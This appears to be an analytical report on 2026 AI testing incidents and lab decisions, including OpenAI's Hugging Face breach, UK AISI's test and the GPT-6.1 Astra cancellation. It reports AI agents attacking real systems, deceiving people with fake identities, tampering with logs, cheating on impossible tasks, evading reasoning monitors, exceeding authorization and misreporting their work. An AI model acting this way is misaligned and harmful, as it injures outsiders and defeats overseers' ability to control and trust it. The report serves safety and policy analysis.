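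WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports sharply different accounts of the firings from the employees and OpenAI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

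OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

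These accounts do not establish whether the firings were retaliation. A company is entitled to punish the misuse of confidential information, and OpenAI may be unable to give details without exposing more of it. But Korbak's job required him to discuss sensitive matters with outsiders, so it is important to know which of his actions OpenAI considers misuse. If his colleagues do not know either, their safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were already having a chilling effect.

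Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff can still raise alarms successfully. On September 28, days before the dismissals became public, the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers raised safety concerns. In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But signing a letter with a thousand others is safer than emailing an executive alone, and the two employees who sent such emails spoke to the Times anonymously.

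### New rules, a lawsuit and European investigations

On June 27, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, a protection the *Challenger* engineers lacked. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

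To make these changes, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security work. One person told Reuters that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Even so, according to 杨, OpenAI admitted in late September that its new protections had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. It then paused training of its most powerful model. The company had become quicker to pause training, but it had not yet solved the containment problem.

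Hugging Face had no say in the tests but was the first to deal with the consequences of the attack. It had to find the intruders, replace stolen credentials and announce a breach before anyone at OpenAI knew who was responsible. A lawsuit or fine can correct such an externality by making the company responsible pay more of the loss.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The employees' emails and the June 27 alert will likely be important to that claim. OpenAI can reply that its agents used previously unknown flaws and behaved in a way no one had seen before. That defense is stronger against the argument that OpenAI should have predicted this particular attack than against the argument that it should have stopped the tests.

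Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect only on August 2, about three weeks after the July attack.

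It is also unclear how far the law applies to internal tests. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers these tests, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. If so, companies would have the least legal incentive to be careful with unreleased models, even though they run those models with the fewest safeguards.

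### Secrecy, pressure and unfamiliarity

OpenAI's main defense is that the danger was new. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and says such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This defense has some merit, because a security team trained to look for human intruders might well see agents leaving each other notes as an oddity, and alignment researchers might not recognize a network scan as their concern.

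But many of the problems were familiar. Researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat on tasks when cheating earns a reward. The creators of the cyber test had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. By the time METR called for independent investigations, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Unfamiliarity can explain why nobody predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but it explains less well why the tests continued once agents had got around their isolation.

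Structural secrecy best explains the restart on July 7. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders approved a repair without knowing what their colleagues had learned on two earlier occasions. Structural secrecy cannot explain why executives rejected the emails, because those executives had read the warning.

The evidence there points to production pressure, because the executives themselves cited the release schedule. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing the industry in general, so his remark adds only a little to the evidence from the emails. Production pressure probably also contributed to the lack of monitoring, which left OpenAI dependent on people to notice the warnings and pass them on.

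Any of the three explanations could fit the June 27 decision. The staff on call may have worried about delaying GPT-5.6, thought hacking was normal in a hacking test, or never heard what the other team had seen in May. Their messages from that day would probably show which one applies, and California's lawyers can now ask a court to make OpenAI produce them.

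## The same failure at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Meta

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked another company during a cyber test. Four days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies such risks, began a cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had attacked real systems during tests, and Google made a similar disclosure in September.

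The known dates support the conclusion that the institute ignored a public warning, but not that Anthropic or Meta did.

| Tests | When the agents acted | When the organization noticed | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three other models | Before July 23 | By July 30 | July 30 |
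| AISI | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 4 |

Anthropic paused all its cyber tests on July 23, according to the trade news site Forkast. It found three incidents in its records of 141,006 test sessions, a figure that *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) takes from Reuters. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, and Mythos 5 came out in June, so the upload almost certainly happened weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

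Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, it found a fourth case, which dated from January, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator that had also examined OpenAI's incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic seems to have reacted to OpenAI's news within two days, but nobody there had noticed for about seven months that one of its models had broken into other people's systems. If Anthropic had found and published the January case at the time, OpenAI and the institute would have had about half a year's warning.

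Meta disclosed in August that a misconfigured outside test had involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* grouped the case with the others. Meta disclosed its case after OpenAI did, but the test may have come earlier.

The same vendor, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had got online in the same way and exploited a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target. One supplier's mistake had affected several developers, the kind of correlated failure that insurers fear from AI.

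### What happened in the institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute was comparing a new simulated computer network with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two networks a total of 122 times and asked each agent to break in and find a hidden piece of data. Some agents went outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into real people's software, partly by deceiving those people with fake identities.

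The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, while some press reports cite 10 runs. Both figures are correct, because an agent could take several actions in one run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions both occurred in a single run. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent, and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These run counts are a better measure of frequency than the total of 19 actions, since most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort to reach the same goal.

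The institute found no resulting harm to anyone outside the institute. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it used an isolated environment to open it. But the institute admits that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

### Why the agents had internet access

The institute wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models. It therefore gave the agents open internet access, since a human attacker can download tools and look things up, and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, as OpenAI had done in its own tests. Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets.

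The institute writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A safe record with weaker models was little evidence that Mythos 5 would be safe. NASA similarly relied on earlier shuttle flights when it launched *Challenger* in much colder weather.

OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, the institute had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. That probably made the misbehavior worse, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

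The UK AI Security Institute could have kept much of the realism while restricting the agents to approved download sites. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, so it had the expertise. The comparison of two test networks also doesn't seem urgent. Pausing for a week or two after OpenAI's announcement would probably have taken some staff time and delayed the result.

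The institute's staff could have stopped the runs at any point, and did stop them within about an hour of the first alert. The developers also had some influence, because the institute depends on them for access to models without classifiers, but they were not supervising the tests. OpenAI learned of the incident only on August 3, six days after it ended. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the institute ran the operation and was responsible for it, and credits the institute with accepting this candidly.

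### The institute's own near miss

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI published its own warning, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one case, staff had accidentally made a task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

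In both the near miss and the later incident, an agent could not solve its task by the intended route and had an open path to the internet. After the near miss, the institute sensibly strengthened its own systems, but this did nothing to protect outsiders whom a future agent might attack. The institute says it did not foresee agents using internet access against real people, and its near miss had not involved an attack on a stranger. OpenAI's announcement provided an example of such an attack four days before the new test began. Together, the two warnings were specific enough for the institute to identify a remedy.

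Earlier examples were already public. In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start, so it used a misconfigured control interface on the host computer to launch a copy of the target that revealed the answer. Around the start of 2026, Alibaba researchers reported that an agent in training had opened a connection to an outside server and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic had described reckless behavior by Claude Mythos Preview and said that such behavior did "not appear to be completely absent" from the final version, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

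The institute had itself published a benchmark in March that measures whether agents can escape from sandboxes. Much of this work was about agents breaking through a barrier, but in the July test no barrier separated the agents from the internet.

### How the institute found out

On the morning of Tuesday, July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The test had begun on Saturday, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. If the agent had not used Tor, the institute might have taken longer to notice.

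It would not have needed to watch many runs. If each Mythos 5 run had a 9 in 43 chance of including an unsanctioned action, the chance of seeing at least one in ten runs would have been

1 − (34/43)^10 ≈ 0.90

or about 90 percent. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, a small, closely watched pilot would have had a good chance of exposing the problem before the institute ran the rest.

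The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It is also adding checks that tasks are solvable. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior.

### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

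The easiest precaution would have been to tell the agents to leave real people alone. The institute had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to teach them to avoid harm. Its follow-up investigation, announced in October, suggests that such an instruction would have helped but would not have solved the problem.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned Mythos 5 to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, this time with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes on its earlier work, for example that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually said that doing so would harm a real person.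 When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Three in 25 is 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent. The model might follow instructions more reliably in the prompt, where they normally appear, than in its notes. It may also have recognized the simulator and behaved worse because no real person was at risk. But in July it had attacked real people while describing them as part of the exercise, so its claim to be in a simulation does little to excuse its behavior.

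Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents. On July 30 it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude treated the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation. It now thinks Claude selectively read the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless about possible harm. An organization that had learned only from the July account would have fixed its network settings and perhaps done nothing else. Early disclosure gives others more time to act, but the first explanation may be incomplete.

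One organization's remedy does not always work at another, either. OpenAI responded to its incident by requiring monitors that read a model's reasoning. New monitors of this kind that Anthropic tried on its own incidents missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the targets were not real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. Newer models are not consistently safer. Järviniemi and colleagues found no continued attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in their reconstruction, but UK AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

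### Why the warning did not change the plan

Legal caution delays warnings. A company that admits its agents attacked someone gives that person evidence for a lawsuit, and The Record reported that the announcements raised questions about liability. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company timed its post so that it and others could complete their disclosure processes. This may explain days or weeks of delay, but it doesn't explain why the institute went ahead, since OpenAI's news was already public.

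A shared private channel would have been more useful before July 21. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting around their isolation in late May and again in June, and other testers could have used that information. By July 25, the institute could learn about the danger without one. On July 27, while the institute's agents were still running, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted that OpenAI's incident "won't be the last of its kind".

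The most likely remaining explanation is that the institute thought its own setup was different. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, and the obvious lesson was to build stronger sandboxes. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so there was nothing to escape from. In its August account, the institute still stressed that "this was not a case of a model escaping". That is correct, but it makes little difference to the people affected. In both tests, a capable agent with its safeguards off could reach outside systems while nobody was watching.

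This is an inference from how the institute describes the incident, not from its internal messages. Four days is also a short time for a large organization to review every test. Anthropic paused its tests in two days, but it may have had more reason to suspect itself because it builds the models it tests.

### How aviation shares near misses

Airlines had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

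The crash helped persuade the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have used it to report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. NASA can't punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

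Voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. But an airline can use them to learn about a specific hazard from another airline's near miss. Experiments have found that near misses can reassure people when they should alarm them, so it also helps to have outside analysts read the reports.

AI companies would find parts of NASA's reporting system hard to copy. NASA can hide who made a mistake because thousands of pilots file reports. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report of a thousand agents using a secret message board would be easy to trace to one of them. Protection from penalties might therefore matter more than anonymity, but that protection would be harder to justify when an agent has already hacked an outsider.

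Pilots also usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but Anthropic could not have reported its January incident because it had not noticed it. Companies can't rely on the agents to report incidents either. In the institute's study of cheating, models often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. A reporting system for agents would therefore require companies to search their own records routinely. Anthropic's August search shows that this is possible on a very large scale, though its hurried July search missed a serious case.

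### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

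The act covers models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. But most near misses in testing fall below its thresholds. Nobody died or was physically injured in the incidents at Anthropic and the institute. OpenAI's incident might qualify under the deception clause, because its agents tried to tamper with logs.

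The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A draft of the code called for companies to analyze the root causes of incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that the EU had not yet explained how. The act's disputed research exemption might remove the duty to report incidents in internal tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether that includes a test that accidentally reaches the real internet.

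Neither law would have required the institute or Irregular to report anything, because the reporting duties apply to companies that develop models. Under both laws, reports also go to officials, who don't have to pass them on to other testers. California will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. That would have been too slow to help the institute, which had four days.

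## Decisions to hold back: GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos

Studying failures alone cannot show what causes inaction, because organizations that heed warnings may face just as much production pressure as those that do not. In 2026, three AI companies each gave something up because of a danger it had measured. OpenAI canceled a release, Anthropic kept a model from the general public, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material from a model's training data.

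### Why OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but did not meet the standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it told users about its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to a passage from the Journal in Reece (2026), *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. The two faults are worse together because a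 user who gets an inaccurate report may never learn that the agent exceeded its instructions.

This time OpenAI's testers had measurements, which those who doubted the April 2025 ChatGPT update had lacked. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when given a very hard or impossible task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to let bad behavior block a launch.

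Jain described the result as a regression from GPT-6 Astra and gave no pass mark. Judging a model against its predecessor sets a low standard if the predecessor behaved badly, and GPT-6 Astra had itself attacked outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. NASA had a similar problem when it judged new O-ring damage against damage it had already accepted.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press accounts do not identify who made the final decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company but objects that a private firm should not be the one to decide whether its own product is safe to release.

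The cancellation came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It could not have served many more customers that month. OpenAI also said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it lost only part of its investment.

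### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying users got it the same day. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating measures capability, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it acted without permission. OpenAI treats "Critical" as a reason for stronger safeguards and does not automatically withhold a model that reaches it. It gave selected organizations access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model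 with this rating, before other customers and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to the new model from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all such requests.

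It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card, the safety report published with it. OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to tell whether its successor had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard for release.

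### Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic also held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network from start to finish.

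Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos on general sale. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It offered them $100 million in free use. Anthropic decided on its own to restrict access, and wrote in the model's system card that its safety policy had not required it to.

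By restricting access, Anthropic gave up sales to non-participants, but it charged participants five times the price of its best public model once their credits ran out. By November it had made restricted access part of its product line, selling the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to all, and as Mythos 5.2, which cybersecurity and biomedical organizations must apply to use. The restriction applied only to customers. In the summer's tests, Mythos 5 attacked real people and systems while Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were using it.

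Moonshot intervened earlier in development. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, while the previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

The timing of this precaution mattered because Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, on November 4 and cannot recall them or add new filters to copies that other people run. However, those people can train the model further and may restore some of what Moonshot removed.

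### What the decisions have in common

OpenAI had also slowed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

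| Decision | Threshold written in advance | Measured danger | Recent incident | Outside attention beforehand | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | No | Yes | Hackers had used Claude in 2025 | Some | Probably considerable |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra (August) | Yes | Yes, preliminary | Its own, in July | High | Unclear |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A bar, but no stated pass mark | Yes | Its own, in July | High | Probably little |
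| Moonshot removes training data (October) | None announced | Yes | Other companies' | High | Unclear |

The only feature clearly present in all four cases is that the danger had been measured. A measurement gives people who want to wait evidence to set against sales forecasts and benchmark scores. But it is not enough on its own, since NASA measured O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch and kept flying, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after measuring its less complete reporting. The companies also chose to announce or confirm all four decisions, so the table would miss a lab that quietly dropped a dangerous model.

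Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, so its restraint can't be explained by embarrassment over the July incidents. That explanation fits OpenAI fairly well. OpenAI had also been cautious earlier with GPT-5.6, but that followed a request from the US government to approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in June in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

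The pauses were also short. OpenAI says it halted certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and restarted its large held-back run on August 28. Short pauses are fine if the company fixes the problem, and OpenAI did add isolation, network controls and monitoring. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework containing the "Critical" threshold just as its model approached that threshold. The revision could tighten or loosen the rules. The extra monitoring is some evidence of tightening, since it adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

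Some also suspect that companies call their models dangerous to advertise them. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the cancellation as hype, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Reece suspects that OpenAI arranged the Journal story to lower expectations before DevDay, which could be true even if the safety concerns were sincere. The commercial explanation is stronger for Mythos, because Anthropic gained publicity and charged a high price. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the organizations that received early access could still repair their software. Mixed motives matter more for predicting whether a company will hold back again when that would mean losing customers.

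### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed that pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety reduces a team's chance of winning. The winning team's AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

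A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains esε/μ. But it wins with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

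es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more safety, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

When teams know only their own capability, each chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can afford a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk and overtake it. With μ = 4 and e = 1, these rules give the following average chances of disaster:

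| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions. These patterns do not hold for all parameter values. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is low, adding a competitor can slightly reduce the danger, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can take more precautions.

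AI companies publish benchmark scores, so they are closest to the bottom row. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos fits, since it had a clear lead in hacking ability in April and could wait. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), but customers thought the two companies were close enough that they threatened to switch.

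The model also explains why a company might want rules that bind its competitors. If every team had to choose full safety, each would keep its 1/n chance of winning and there would be no disaster. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, though agreement could be difficult. OpenAI has since called for industry and global standards on when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. Such proposals could also help a leading lab protect its position, depending on where the limits are set.

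The model also describes 2026 poorly in other ways. It has one race and one winner, but OpenAI canceled an AI model and was selling a better one seven weeks later. Safety in the model only slows a team down, while many customers would pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions and reports honestly. Companies can also face lawsuits and regulators after disasters far smaller than the one in the model. Finally, the information that increases the danger in the model is about which team is ahead. The model does not consider information about hazards, so it gives no reason to keep near misses secret.

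### Why prevention earns little credit

Even without a competitor, an organization can neglect prevention because the benefits are hard to see. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), the MIT management scholars Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explain this neglect by noting that a firm's output depends on how many hours people spend producing things and on how well its equipment and procedures work. When output falls short, managers can demand more production immediately or set aside time for maintenance and training. Time spent on maintenance and training reduces output before it improves anything.

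Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, with 30 on production and 10 on upkeep, and makes one unit per hour of production. If its manager moves all 40 hours to production, weekly output jumps from 30 units to 40. If productivity then falls by 2 percent a week for lack of upkeep, output stays above 30 for about 14 weeks, since

40 × 0.98^14 ≈ 30.1

A manager whose bosses check results every quarter would look successful throughout the first quarter. By the time output falls below its old level, the team is under pressure to catch up and has even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. Managers may also blame the workers. Output rose when managers pushed them harder, which seems to confirm that they had been slacking.

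Voters create similar incentives for governments. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. The exact figure is uncertain, and the US National Institute of Building Sciences put the benefit of federal grants for reducing disaster damage at about $4 per dollar in 2005 and $6 in 2017. Even the lowest estimate suggests that the government was spending too little on preparedness.

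Voters may have a sensible reason to favor disaster relief over prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters often cannot tell a necessary precaution from a wasteful project that benefits a politician's friends. Relief after a flood is easier to judge because everyone can see the flood. People judging OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra have the same difficulty as voters judging a precaution, because they cannot see what the model would have done.

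The Year 2000 computer repairs show how long such uncertainty can last. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent, by common estimates, several hundred billion dollars checking and fixing them, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of this money was wasted. Countries and small businesses that had done little had few serious problems, which suggests that many organizations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who worked on the repairs, defended them in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, by pointing to the many serious faults that engineers had found and corrected beforehand. Places that prepared less also tended to rely less on computers, and they benefited from software that vendors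 had already fixed for everyone.

Some uncorrected faults did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. This shows that some repairs were necessary, but not that all the spending was. To settle the dispute, researchers would have needed to run similar systems with and without the repairs, and few organizations kept an unrepaired copy. OpenAI could still make a similar comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra by letting outside researchers test it in a secure sandbox alongside the models it did release.

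## When ignoring a warning is reasonable

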